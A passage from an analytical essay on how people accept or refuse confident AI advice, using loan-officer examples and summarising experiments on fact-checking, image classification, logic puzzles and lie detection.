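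The equivalence does not hold when people's cutoffs differ because their abilities differ. Suppose two officers have the usual costs, but one is right on 90% of files and the other on all of them. Their cutoffs are 0.75 and 0.85. Given advice with 80% confidence, the first accepts it and gains 0.1 points. The second correctly refuses it, since accepting would lose her 0.1 points. The average gain is 0.05 points, but a designer who used the average cutoff of 0.80 and an acceptance rate of 50% would calculate a gain of zero.

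#### Smooth curves and training

A smooth acceptance curve also removes the flat stretch in the objective that stalled training for Bansal and colleagues. The table shows the score for one file by the probability the model assigns to the right answer. The "varied cutoffs" columns use officers with cutoffs spread evenly from 50% to 100%, who each earn 0.5 points when working alone.

| Probability of the right answer | Cutoff rule, partial credit | Varied cutoffs, partial credit | Varied cutoffs, actual outcomes |
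|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

"Partial credit" is the expected utility that Bansal and colleagues train on, and "actual outcomes" is their empirical utility.

In both columns with varied cutoffs, a small change in the model almost always changes the score, which gives training a signal to follow. But with partial credit, the score drops from 0.50 to 0.44 as the model moves from complete uncertainty to mild confidence in the right answer, so training could still keep an unsure model unsure. With actual outcomes, the score keeps rising as the model becomes more confident in the right answer.

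Under a single cutoff, the score for actual outcomes changes only in sudden jumps, so it is of little use for training. Bansal and colleagues report that optimizing it directly in small steps was not effective. A more realistic account of people could therefore make training easier, and it would also let the designer train on actual outcomes, which are what matter.

The possibility of refusal creates a new incentive to exaggerate. If a borrower has an 80% chance of repaying, the model's average score is 0.56 when it reports 80% and 0.60 when it reports 100%, because more officers accept the exaggerated figure. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) deliberately uses this kind of adjustment, choosing the advice with a model of human behaviour fitted to data.

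### Refusing advice on some kinds of case

People may also refuse equally confident advice more often on some files than on others. Suppose the officer accepts 90% of confident recommendations on farm loans but only 20% on restaurant loans, which she believes she understands better than any software. Each type makes up half the files. Model C is 90% accurate on farm loans and 98% on restaurant loans, while model D is 95% accurate on farm loans and 90% on restaurant loans.

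| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if she accepts all of this advice | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Actual gain | 0.181 | 0.21 |

D is the better choice because the officer ignores most of C's excellent advice on restaurants. C ranks higher under the cutoff rule because of that advice. D becomes better than C once her acceptance rate on restaurants falls below 62.5% of her rate on farms.

To avoid the mistake, the designer needs to know which advice she refuses, because her overall acceptance rate is not enough. She accepts 55% of the confident advice from either model, so a designer who scaled both gains by 55% would still choose C.

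An acceptance rate as low as 20% is plausible. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025), highly self-confident people accepted only 29.8% of recommendations from an AI with a stated accuracy of 80%.

Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022) make this argument in general terms in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*. If a person refuses advice on a case, their own decision stands, whichever model gave the advice. The designer can therefore ignore those outcomes when comparing models and choose the one with the fewest errors, weighting each case by the chance that the person accepts advice on it. By definition, no other model of the same type has a lower expected loss.

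This works because the chance of acceptance depends on the case and not on the model, so the designer can fix the weights before training. Bansal and colleagues also considered weighting cases, but under the cutoff rule the weights depend on the confidence of a model that hasn't been trained yet. In their early attempts, alternating between training the model and updating the weights tended to oscillate.

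Wolczynski and colleagues also ran simulations in which the pattern of refusals changed the ranking. Unlike the loan officer, their simulated people were more accurate on some cases than on others. The table shows the percentage of final decisions that were wrong with each of two advisers on the FICO credit data. Neither adviser has any information about refusals. One is designed only for accuracy and advises on every case. The other uses the person's past decisions to predict when advice would help.

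| Where the person accepts advice | No AI | Accuracy-only adviser | Adviser that uses past decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only where they are weak | 22.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| Mostly where they are weak | 22.9 | 24.1 | 21.5 |
| Only where they are strong | 22.0 | 41.2 | 25.2 |

The accuracy-only adviser is the best option for people who know their own weaknesses perfectly, but it is worse than having no AI for people who know them only roughly. The order of the two advisers reversed between the first and second rows on three of the five datasets, and these reversals didn't depend on any large change in the advisers themselves. The simulated people always accepted or always refused advice on a given case, whereas real people are less consistent.

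### Refusals that take time

Up to this point, an officer who refuses advice has been no worse off than if she had never seen it. But it takes time to read a recommendation, compare it with the file and decide against it. If each refusal costs her k points, showing her the advice adds

p(1 + β)(q − c) − (1 − p)k.

This is positive only if

q > c + (1 − p)k / (p(1 + β)).

With k = 0.1, advice is worth showing if it is more than 77.1% accurate at an acceptance rate of 70%, or more than 86.7% accurate at a rate of 30%. If the user accepts less than a sixth of the advice, even perfect advice isn't worth showing. A designer who assumes the cutoff rule would set the threshold at 75% in every case and show some advice that wastes more time than it saves.

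The loss from refusals can also change which model is better. Model B gives confident advice on more files than model A, so the officer has more advice to refuse. If she accepts less than about 28% of the confident advice, and the software hides all advice below the cutoff, model A is better.

Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, count the effort differently. In their setting an expert decides first and then sees the advice, and they subtract a penalty for every recommendation that contradicts the expert, whether or not the expert accepts it. That seems more realistic for a careful reader, who has to think about the disagreement either way. If the loan officer lost 0.1 points for every recommendation she saw, a recommendation would have to be more than 82.1% accurate at 70% acceptance and 91.7% at 30%.

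Their simulations included an adviser that took account of this cost but was designed on the assumption that people would accept its advice. In some settings, this adviser left the team worse off than the expert working alone. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) reports a large experiment with real people, who made better decisions when advice appeared only where it was likely to help than when it appeared every time.

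#### Withholding advice can change the acceptance rate

The calculation holds p fixed, but people may accept the remaining advice at a different rate once the system withholds some. Suppose the officer accepts half of the advice she sees, and each refusal subtracts 0.1 points. The advice is 95% accurate on 40 files and 82% accurate on another 60. Showing the weaker advice adds 1.2 points in total, so under the formula, showing it is better. But if hiding it would raise her acceptance of the stronger advice from 50% to more than 56%, she would do better without it.

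Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested whether withholding some advice affects people's acceptance of the rest. In their preregistered experiment on personal finance decisions, some participants received AI advice on every decision, while others received it on only some. The AI withheld advice at random and the advice it gave was always sound, so any difference in acceptance came from the experience of selective advice rather than from better advice.

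When the AI withheld some of its advice, people who considered themselves experts accepted more of what it gave, while others tended to accept less. The self-rated experts also accepted less as the session went on if the AI always gave advice, and withholding some advice reduced this decline. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of repeatedly weighing the AI's advice against one's own judgment. The right threshold for showing advice therefore depends on the user, and a designer who estimates p from a system that always advises may get the wrong value for one that sometimes withholds advice.

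### Refusing the advice that is wrong

None of the refusals considered so far depended on whether the advice was right. An officer who has information missing from the model, such as that a restaurant is about to lose its lease, may refuse wrong advice more often than right advice.

Suppose she receives 100 recommendations with 90% confidence, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. She refuses 10% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones, then works those 15 files herself with her usual 90% accuracy. She earns 81 points from the right advice she accepts, loses 4 on the wrong advice, and earns 7.5 on the files she works, for a total of 84.5. Accepting everything would have earned her 80. If she had refused 15 recommendations at random, she would have earned 75.5.

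The cutoff rule therefore understates what this officer contributes, although she breaks it on 15% of the confident files.

To beat full acceptance, she has to refuse wrong advice more than

q(1 − c) / ((1 − q)c)

times as often as correct advice. At 90% accuracy this ratio is 3, and in the example her ratio is 6. At 95% accuracy she needs a ratio above 6.3, and at 99% above 33, because wrong advice is so rare that most of her refusals will be mistakes. Just above the cutoff, almost any ability to tell good advice from bad is enough.

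The participants in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* were much less discerning than the officer. They refused 39% of the wrong suggestions and 23% of the correct ones, a ratio of 1.7. With the officer's payoffs, refusing at these rates would beat accepting everything only if the advice were less than about 84% accurate.

People who refused a wrong suggestion were also right only 28.9% of the time, so assuming that the officer stays 90% accurate on files the model got wrong is optimistic. Her advantage over full acceptance would disappear if she were right on only about half of the files where she refused a wrong recommendation.

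On some tasks, people can gain little by choosing which AI advice to accept. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. The AI was so consistently better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their judgements. They also found that people made better choices about which advice to accept when told the AI's accuracy than when shown heatmap explanations, although the losses from accepting too much or too little advice were about the same in both conditions.

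The same people can also judge advice well in some cases and poorly in others. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, where merchants overrode about 71% of a data-driven tool's recommendations. The overrides raised profitability for products with growing sales and lowered it for products in decline, reducing it by 5.8% overall.

Discernment can also change the ranking of models. Suppose a rival model is 93% accurate on the same 100 files, but its mistakes are so subtle that the officer refuses 10% of its correct advice and 10% of its incorrect advice. She earns 82.4 points with the rival and 84.5 with the 90% accurate model, whose mistakes she can often spot. The cutoff rule predicts 86 points with the rival and 80 with the other model, so a designer who relied on it would choose the rival.

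## A direct measurement: fact-checking with a calibrated AI

How much harm refusals do depends on how accurate people are when they see confident advice. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured this accuracy in an experiment where 3,501 people checked facts with an AI's help. They told participants that the AI's probabilities were calibrated and tested whether they had understood this. The results therefore show how people behave when the AI's stated confidence is reliable. The August 2026 version of the working paper adds estimates for a newer AI.

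### When people would do better to follow the AI

Each statement in the experiment is either true or false, and the AI gives a probability x that it is true. As advice, an x of 0.9 means "true, 90% confident", and an x of 0.1 means "false, 90% confident". V(x) is the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see x.

Someone who always follows the AI answers "true" when x is above 0.5 and "false" when it is below. Because x is calibrated, this person is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger, so at x = 0.8 they are right 80% of the time. If people who see 0.8 are right only 75% of the time, they would have done better to follow the AI, but if they are right 85% of the time, their own judgment is improving on the AI's answers.

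A perfectly rational person who wants to be accurate will have an accuracy of at least max(x, 1 − x), since they can always follow the AI. Under the cutoff rule, V(x) should equal exactly max(x, 1 − x) wherever the confidence is above the cutoff, and people's unaided accuracy everywhere else.

### Stage 1: two errors that nearly cancel

In July 2024, 1,501 US adults from Prolific, an online platform for paid research, judged 30 statements each. The statements came from a database of claims about Wikipedia content, of which 65.4% were true. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, assessed each statement without web access. Participants saw its probability that the statement was true and a link to a Google search, then gave their own probability on a slider. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy, and they saw the correct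 answer after every statement.

People did worse than the AI's own answer when x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, which is when the AI's confidence was above roughly two thirds. They did better between those values. At x = 0.5, where following the AI is no better than tossing a coin, they were right 62% of the time.

Overall they scored 73.5%, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone. The difference is small because people gained about 1.8 points on the statements where the AI was unsure and lost about 1.6 on those where it was confident. A study that reported only overall accuracy would have missed both effects.

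Moehring told Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, that people sometimes overrode the AI even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true.

#### Less effort, but not none

Participants spent an average of about 47 seconds on each statement. They spent about 40% less time when the AI was certain that a statement was true than when it gave the statement a 50% chance of being true. They also clicked the search link less often when the AI was confident.

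The cutoff rule assumes that people who accept advice on a case do none of the work themselves. These participants still did more than half of the work on statements where the AI was certain, and across the confident range they were less accurate than if they had done none. For a designer who takes human time into account, as Bansal and colleagues do, the cutoff rule is therefore wrong about both the time saved and the accuracy.

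The drop in effort explains little of the lost accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that it made people's own information less accurate by 2.7 percentage points on statements the AI rated below 25%, and by almost nothing on the others. It could matter more in jobs where checking is long and dull. Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argues that workers check less carefully as AI improves, because they rarely find a mistake, and that employers must then pay more to motivate them. (Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* summarizes the argument.)

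### Stage 2: automating the confident cases

In *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) used the stage 1 results to choose five designs and predict how accurate each would be. They registered the designs and their cutoffs before running the second stage, in which a new group of 2,000 people judged eight statements under each design, in random order.

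| Design | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Seconds of human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 |
| People see every assessment | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 |
| People see one of three levels (24%, 57% or 81% true) | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 |
| AI decides confident cases, people see its assessment of the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 |
| AI decides confident cases, people get no individual assessments for the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 |

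The fourth design uses the AI's answer without human review when x is below 0.33 or above 0.69. Participants judged only the remaining statements, and the researchers combined their results with the AI's known accuracy on the automated ones. This is a better test than the calculation by Nguyen and colleagues, described earlier, because participants judged the unsure cases under the design being evaluated.

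If people who see every assessment follow the cutoff rule, with cutoffs at the same two values, they accept exactly the answers that the fourth design automates, so the second and fourth designs should score about the same. The second design scored 2.6 percentage points lower, which is an estimate of the loss in accuracy that the assumption leaves out on this task. The loss fell entirely on the confident statements, which were a little over half of the total, so people were about 5 points less accurate than the AI on those. The assumption also leaves out about 25 seconds of work per statement, minus the few seconds it takes to read and accept a recommendation.

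The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The stage 1 data implied a gap of 1.6 points, while a comparison using only the first design each person encountered gave 3.1. People who saw every assessment did worse in stage 2 than in stage 1, possibly because they had more statements to judge and worked faster.

The results fit the other half of the cutoff rule better, that people ignore advice below the cutoff. If they do, seeing that advice shouldn't affect their accuracy, and the last two designs were almost equally accurate. The 0.2-point difference could easily be chance. This shows only that the uncertain advice didn't help people much, not that they ignored it.

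#### Could people have been using the wrong cutoff?

The 2.6-point estimate assumes that people would choose the cutoffs that maximize accuracy. Someone with a lower cutoff would accept more weak advice. But even someone who accepted everything would score 73.3%, a point more than participants scored when they saw every assessment.

A cutoff that is too high could explain the result. Someone who accepts advice only at 90% confidence loses accuracy on all the statements where the AI's confidence is between about 70% and 90%. If participants had different high cutoffs, their average accuracy could be below the AI's throughout the confident range. Some comments after the experiment suggest this. One participant reported trusting the AI when its probability was above 50%, while another stopped looking at the number.

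The experiment can't settle this because the published curves are averages across people. Either way, a designer who assumed a single cutoff at the best value would have overestimated accuracy.

### What accuracy reveals about acceptance

V(x) measures how often people are right, and the same accuracy can result from many different acceptance rates. In the three-level design, when participants saw "24% true", they were right 73% of the time, and following the AI would have made them right 76% of the time. They may have disagreed with the AI on only 3% of these statements and been wrong each time. Or they may have disagreed with it on 51%, correcting all of its mistakes (24% of the statements) and rejecting its correct answers on another 27%. The share of their answers that matched the AI's could therefore be anywhere from 49% to 97%.

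A narrower estimate is possible by comparing these results with people's accuracy on the same kinds of statements without advice.

| Level shown | Accuracy with no advice | Accuracy with advice | Accuracy of following the AI | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% true | 61% | 73% | 76% | 80% |
| 81% true | 74% | 78% | 81% | 57% |

If people accepted advice at random and otherwise gave the answer they would have given alone, the last column would be their acceptance rate. For example, accepting 80% of the first kind of advice would give an accuracy of 0.8 × 76 + 0.2 × 61 = 73. The true rates are lower if people refused wrong advice more often than correct advice. The percentages are also rough, because a one-point error in any accuracy figure changes them noticeably.

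Still, these results suggest that people relied substantially on confident advice. They were much more accurate with it than without it, and the cutoff rule overstated the improvement by about a quarter for one kind of advice and three quarters for the other. If the difference between the two kinds is real, it could affect the choice between models, as in the earlier example of farm and restaurant loans. A model whose strength is spotting true statements would look better under the cutoff rule than it performs in practice.

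The paper's appendix also graphs how often people's answers matched the AI's at each value of x. As explained earlier, such a rate can overstate acceptance, but Agarwal and colleagues draw a design lesson from it. If a designer only wanted people to agree with the AI, showing one of two signals, "probably true" or "probably false", would work better than showing exact probabilities. For accuracy, exact probabilities were at least as good as any vaguer signal.

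### Overconfidence or distrust

People might do worse than a confident AI because they trust it too little or because they trust themselves too much. Both would produce the same V(x). Some participants were too sure of themselves. When they set the slider to 0% true, 29% of the statements were true, and when they set it to 100%, 16% were false. Mistakes in the database may explain some of this. The researchers checked 50 statements, disagreed with the label on three, and found too little evidence to decide on three more.

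To separate the two causes, Agarwal and colleagues worked out how people combined their own information with the AI's:

1. They took the slider answers from people with no advice and recorded how often statements were true at each slider position. This showed how much people's own information was really worth.
2. They adjusted this for effort, because people who see confident advice do less research.
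3. They compared the adjusted distribution with the slider answers of people who saw the AI's assessments. Someone whose answer ranked at the 70th percentile among people who saw a given x was assumed to have own information at the 70th percentile too.
4. They compared the resulting rule for combining information with the best possible one.

People gave far too much weight to their own information and only slightly too little to the AI's. Correcting the first error would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, correcting the second would raise it by 0.1, and correcting everything would raise it by 2.2.

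In a simpler version of the model, people multiply the log-odds from their own evidence by 1.6 and the log-odds from the AI by 0.8. If the two sources are independent, both multipliers should be 1. Suppose true and false statements are equally common. The AI gives a statement an 80% chance of being true, but a participant's own search points to a 72% chance that it is false. Combining the two correctly gives a 61% chance that it is true, so the participant should accept the AI's answer. With the estimated multipliers, the participant arrives at 40% and rejects it. Correcting only the AI's multiplier raises this to 47%, so the participant still rejects the answer. Correcting only the multiplier on the participant's own evidence raises it to 54%, enough to accept.

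The method assumes that everyone combines information in the same way and that the recorded measures of effort capture how advice changed people's research. The researchers also did not preregister this analysis. But the effect of overconfidence is so much larger than the effect of distrust that moderate errors in these assumptions probably wouldn't change which is larger.

The explanation may not hold for experts. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave too little weight to the AI and also overlooked that it was reading the same X-ray they were. The fact-checkers needed a more realistic view of their own ability, but such a view would do little for these radiologists.

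### How well the results carry over

The participants were online workers judging politically neutral statements for small payments, whereas a loan officer has more experience and more to lose. The immediate feedback and the explanation of calibration should have helped participants use the AI well, so people in ordinary workplaces might do worse, though they might do better if they have useful information that the AI lacks.

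The predictions in the second stage also assume that V(x) depends only on the number people see. For example, people who see 57% should be equally accurate whether it is the AI's assessment of one statement or the average for a group. This assumption can fail. Clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues behaved differently after a deferral message than with no AI at all. In the fact-checking experiment, people with no advice did 1.6 points better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI also tend to be easy for people. The 2.6-point gap doesn't depend on this assumption, because the researchers ran both designs.

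The estimates for newer models do depend on it. Agarwal and colleagues used the V(x) they had measured in 2024 to calculate how people would perform with the assessments of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. They did this on a sample of 5,000 statements, so the GPT-4o figures differ slightly from those above.

| AI | AI alone | People see every assessment | AI decides confident cases, people see the rest |
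|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no web access | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web access | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% |

The last column is roughly what a designer would expect from people who follow the cutoff rule. That expectation is too high by 1.6 points with GPT-4o and by 3.7 with the best version of Sol, because a better AI is confident about more statements, so there is more good advice that people can refuse. The designer would expect a gain of 11 points from replacing GPT-4o with this version of Sol, but the calculation gives about 9.

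The designer would still choose the right model, since all the columns rank the three models in the same order. This is only weakly reassuring, because the models differ so much that almost any assumption would give the correct ranking. People may also trust a newer model more than they trusted GPT-4o, which would make the gap smaller.

With Sol, people also have less to contribute. The best design still gives them 13.9% of the statements, but their judgement adds only 0.4 points to what the AI achieves alone.

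### When a person has to decide

In this experiment, automating the confident cases recovered the accuracy that people lost by refusing good advice, and it cut human time by more than half. It also left little room for improvement. A statistical formula given people's answers and the AI's assessments reached 75.3% accuracy, barely more than the 74.9% from automation.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) provides weaker evidence for the same remedy on another task. A rule that automated the cases with a clear favourite among the AI's answers was more accurate than any of the other arrangements. The researchers calculated this from answers people had already given under a different design, and treat it only as a benchmark.

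A bank should therefore measure how accurate its officers are at each level of the model's confidence, rather than copy the cutoffs of 0.33 and 0.69. It should automate only where the officers are less accurate than the model. If officers often have information that the model lacks, V(x) may stay above max(x, 1 − x) even at 95% confidence, and automation would then make decisions less accurate.

The law may also be an obstacle. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. The preamble gives the example of automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right doesn't apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A bank that relies on the contract or consent exception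 must at least let applicants obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Having an officer sign each decision may not be enough to avoid these rules. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the EU's Court of Justice, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA maintained that its clients made the actual decisions. According to the National Law Review, the court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) reports that the court relied on the finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

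If a bank's officers followed the cutoff rule, a court might treat a confident prediction of default as an automated decision, even though an officer signed the refusal. SCHUFA was an outside agency, so the ruling may not extend to a bank's own software. But where the law requires a person's judgement to count, a designer can't comfortably assume that it will have no effect when the AI is confident.

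If a person has to decide every case, showing all the assessments worked best in the experiment, and the three-level version did just as well. Both were about 3.5 points more accurate than giving no advice, but automation would have added another 2.6 points. Exaggerating the displayed confidence might recover some of this, but Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the benefit would disappear once people noticed. Since most of the loss came from overconfidence, they suggest training people to correctly weigh their own information and the AI's, though they did not test this.

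## How people respond to confident advice in other studies

The fact-checking experiment measured how accurate people are when they see confident advice, not how often they accept it. A direct test of the cutoff rule would record each person's own answer, show them a recommendation with its confidence, and count how often those who disagree switch to the recommendation. If the rule holds, they will always switch when the confidence is above some level and never when it is below.

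Few studies both show participants a confidence level, rather than just a flag, and record what they would have answered alone. But several come close enough to give a rough estimate of how often people accept advice at different confidence levels.

### Noisy photographs with feedback

Some of the evidence that most favours the rule is a few years old. In *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) asked people to sort noisy photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as chair, dog and truck. The screen highlighted the AI's candidate categories, with darker shades for higher confidence. Each participant worked with one of three AIs, whose accuracy was below, similar to or above that of the average person. Participants saw the correct answer after every photograph.

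Of the participants, 75 answered alone before they saw the advice, so the researchers could simply count switches. Another 60 saw the photograph and the advice together, as people often do at work. For this group the researchers had to estimate how often the advice changed an answer:

1. These participants also classified some photographs without advice. From those answers, the model estimates each person's skill and each photograph's difficulty, and hence the probability u that a given person would get a given photograph right alone. The formula is ln(u/(1 − u)) = s × skill − difficulty, where s is how strongly the photograph separates skilled people from unskilled ones.
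2. The model assumes that people keep their answer if the AI agrees with it, and otherwise switch to the AI's answer with probability p. When the AI is right, the final answer is therefore right with probability u + (1 − u)p.
3. The value of p can differ with the AI's confidence, the person's own confidence and the AI used. The researchers looked for the values that best explain people's final answers.

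Suppose a participant would get 60% of a set of photographs right alone, and 80% right when the AI shows the correct answer. If p is the chance that she accepts the advice when she would otherwise be wrong, then 0.6 + 0.4p = 0.8, so p is 0.5. Her answers match the correct advice 80% of the time, but she accepts it only half the time when it could change her answer.

The estimates for the 60 people showed the same pattern as the switches by the other 75. People switched more often when the AI was more confident, as the cutoff rule predicts. But they also switched more often when they were unsure of their own answer and when the AI was more accurate, so a single cutoff on the AI's confidence can't describe their behaviour.

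Participants in the study by Tejeda and colleagues used the advice well. Even advice from the AI that was less accurate than the average person made people more accurate. The study also compared people's strategies with randomly drawn ones. A strategy was defined by how often a person switched to the AI's answer at each combination of their own confidence and the AI's. The average participant's strategy scored in or near the top 10%. This test is not very demanding, because a random strategy may well refuse advice when the AI is sure and accept it when the AI is unsure.

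Tejeda and colleagues suggest two reasons for this success. Most people are experts at recognizing everyday objects, so they have a good sense of when they are guessing. The constant feedback also let participants learn how far to trust the AI. A loan officer may have neither that expertise nor constant feedback.

A follow-up experiment tested whether people need to see the confidence at all. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, a paper from 2023, gave 135 people a similar task. All of them answered alone first, but only about half saw the AI's confidence along with its answer. The effect depended on which AI they had:

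| AI | Effect of showing confidence on the odds of switching | Effect on the odds of a correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than people | +56% | −23% |
| About as accurate as people | +41% | no significant effect |
| More accurate than people | −30% | +14% |

People clearly respond to displayed confidence, but seeing the weakest AI's confidence made them perform worse. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that this AI's confidence misled people because it was the most poorly calibrated of the three. Their experiment can't confirm this because the AIs also differed in accuracy.

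### Logic puzzles with confident mistakes

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports a newer experiment that deliberately gave people confidence labels that were sometimes misleading. In it, 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. They answered alone, then saw a suggestion labelled with high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The "AI" was a script that gave the right answer to 10 of the puzzles. On eight puzzles, the suggestion was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, so the label fitted. On seven, it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence, and the other five had medium confidence.

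Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles where the label fitted and by 2 points where it didn't. The study compared different puzzles rather than groups of people with different AIs, and everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order. The researchers acknowledge that part of the difference may therefore come from the puzzles themselves.

They report reliance at each level of confidence as odds, which correspond to approximately these rates:

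| AI's stated confidence | People who were wrong and switched to the right answer it suggested | People who were right and ended up wrong after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60–65% | about a third |
| Medium | about 40% | under 10% |
| Low | 15–20% | 10–15% |

This is close to the direct test described above. In the table, the cutoff rule fits responses to low-confidence suggestions better than responses to high-confidence ones. People mostly ignored low-confidence suggestions. But when they had the wrong answer and the AI confidently suggested the right one, their final answer was still wrong more than a third of the time. Some of the changes may also have come from rethinking the puzzle, because people saw it twice.

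Neither kind of refusal helped participants much. In a pilot study, people working alone solved only about 26% of the puzzles, while the AI was right on half of them, so the average participant would have done better to accept every suggestion, whatever its label. But nobody told the participants how reliable the labels were, and ignoring a suggestion marked as low-confidence is usually sensible.

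Fregosi and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy that fits this pattern. People were more likely to trust recommendations with confidence above 80% and more sceptical of those below 60%.

People do not always ignore uncertain advice, however. The participants in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, discussed earlier, adopted most of a model's low-confidence suggestions. But they saw no label marking these suggestions as uncertain, so they could hardly have discounted them for that reason.

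### When accepting advice means accusing someone

The cutoff rule treats equally confident recommendations alike, whatever they recommend. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, tested this with lie detection. Their 373 participants read short accounts of events such as a car accident or a missed deadline and judged whether each was true. Alongside each account they saw a fictitious AI's judgement on a slider from −50 (a lie) to +50 (the truth), with values near zero for low confidence. They answered on an identical slider, without first judging the account on their own. Some participants were told the AI was 89% accurate, and the others were told it was 54% accurate.

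The paper reports that people deviated more from the AI when it was more confident, especially when it called an account a lie. Deviation was measured as the distance between the two sliders, so this result doesn't show that confidence made people less likely to accept advice. Someone who ignored the AI and always answered +5 would be 10 points away from an AI judgement of −5 and 50 points away from one of −45. The distance would grow with the AI's confidence even though the person's behaviour never changed.

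A better way to see how people responded is to look at where their own sliders ended up. Adding the average deviation to the middle of each confidence band gives these approximate answers:

| AI's judgement | People's average answer, 89% accurate AI | People's average answer, 54% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lie, −40 to −50 | −19 | −6 |
| Lie, −20 to −29 | −10 | −3 |
| Lie, 0 to −9 | +3 | +1 |
| Truth, 0 to +9 | +13 | +11 |
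| Truth, +20 to +29 | +21 | +14 |
| Truth, +40 to +50 | +30 | +22 |

People followed confident accusations, but only partway. Even with the less accurate AI, the median distance between people's answers and the AI's most confident accusations was 31 points. Those accusations were all at −40 or below, so at least half of the answers were still on the "lie" side.

How people respond to confident advice depends on what it says. With the 89% accurate AI, people's average answer was 30 points from the centre when the AI was very confident that an account was true, but only 19 points when it was very confident that the account was a lie. Loconte and colleagues point out that people generally assume that others are honest, and that falsely accusing someone has negative social consequences. Participants who thought they were better at the task than the AI also tended to deviate more from its advice.

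How far people should have followed the AI's accusations depends on its accuracy. The researchers assigned the confidence levels at random, so the AI was no more accurate when it was more confident. If the slider is read as a probability, people should answer about 39 points from the centre when the AI is right 89% of the time, and about 4 points when it is right 54% of the time. An average answer of −6 to the weaker AI's most confident accusations was therefore reasonable. People were too willing to believe the same AI when its answer was "truth".

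When people used the better AI, their caution made them less accurate than the AI alone. The AI's AUC was 0.90, which here means that a randomly chosen true account scored higher on the slider than a randomly chosen lie 90% of the time. People who used this AI had an AUC of 0.76. With the weaker AI, people's AUC of 0.57 was not significantly different from the AI's own 0.54.

People don't always resist negative verdicts. In the fact-checking experiment, they seemed to make better use of advice that a statement was probably false than of advice that it was probably true. But calling a statement false doesn't accuse anyone of lying to an insurer. A loan officer might accept a confident "repay" more readily than a confident "default", since the latter means turning someone away. If so, a designer who estimated a single acceptance curve for both verdicts would overvalue a model that is mainly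 good at spotting defaults.

### Ten datasets and a second opinion

The experiments so far each use one task. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets containing over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer and bowel lesions, spotting deepfakes and false headlines, and predicting re-arrest. Some of the AIs gave only an answer, while others also gave a confidence level or a probability.

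On average, the AI was right 77% of the time, and people disagreed with it in about a third of cases. When they disagreed, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong, or about 29% of the time overall.

This low rate does not refute the cutoff rule, because people might accept everything above a very high cutoff and nothing below it. Berger and colleagues do not break down acceptance by the AI's confidence. But people were poor at choosing which advice to accept, since they refused 66% of the correct advice and 80% of the wrong advice.

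These rates are less precise than they look. In six of the datasets, the same people judged the same cases with and without advice, though the doctors who diagnosed bowel lesions made the two judgments at least two weeks apart and may have changed their minds on their own. For the other four, the researchers had to compare separate groups. They also counted acceptance as zero for cases where everyone without advice already agreed with the AI. This probably lowers the estimates, because nobody could switch in those cases.

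#### Collecting the judgements separately

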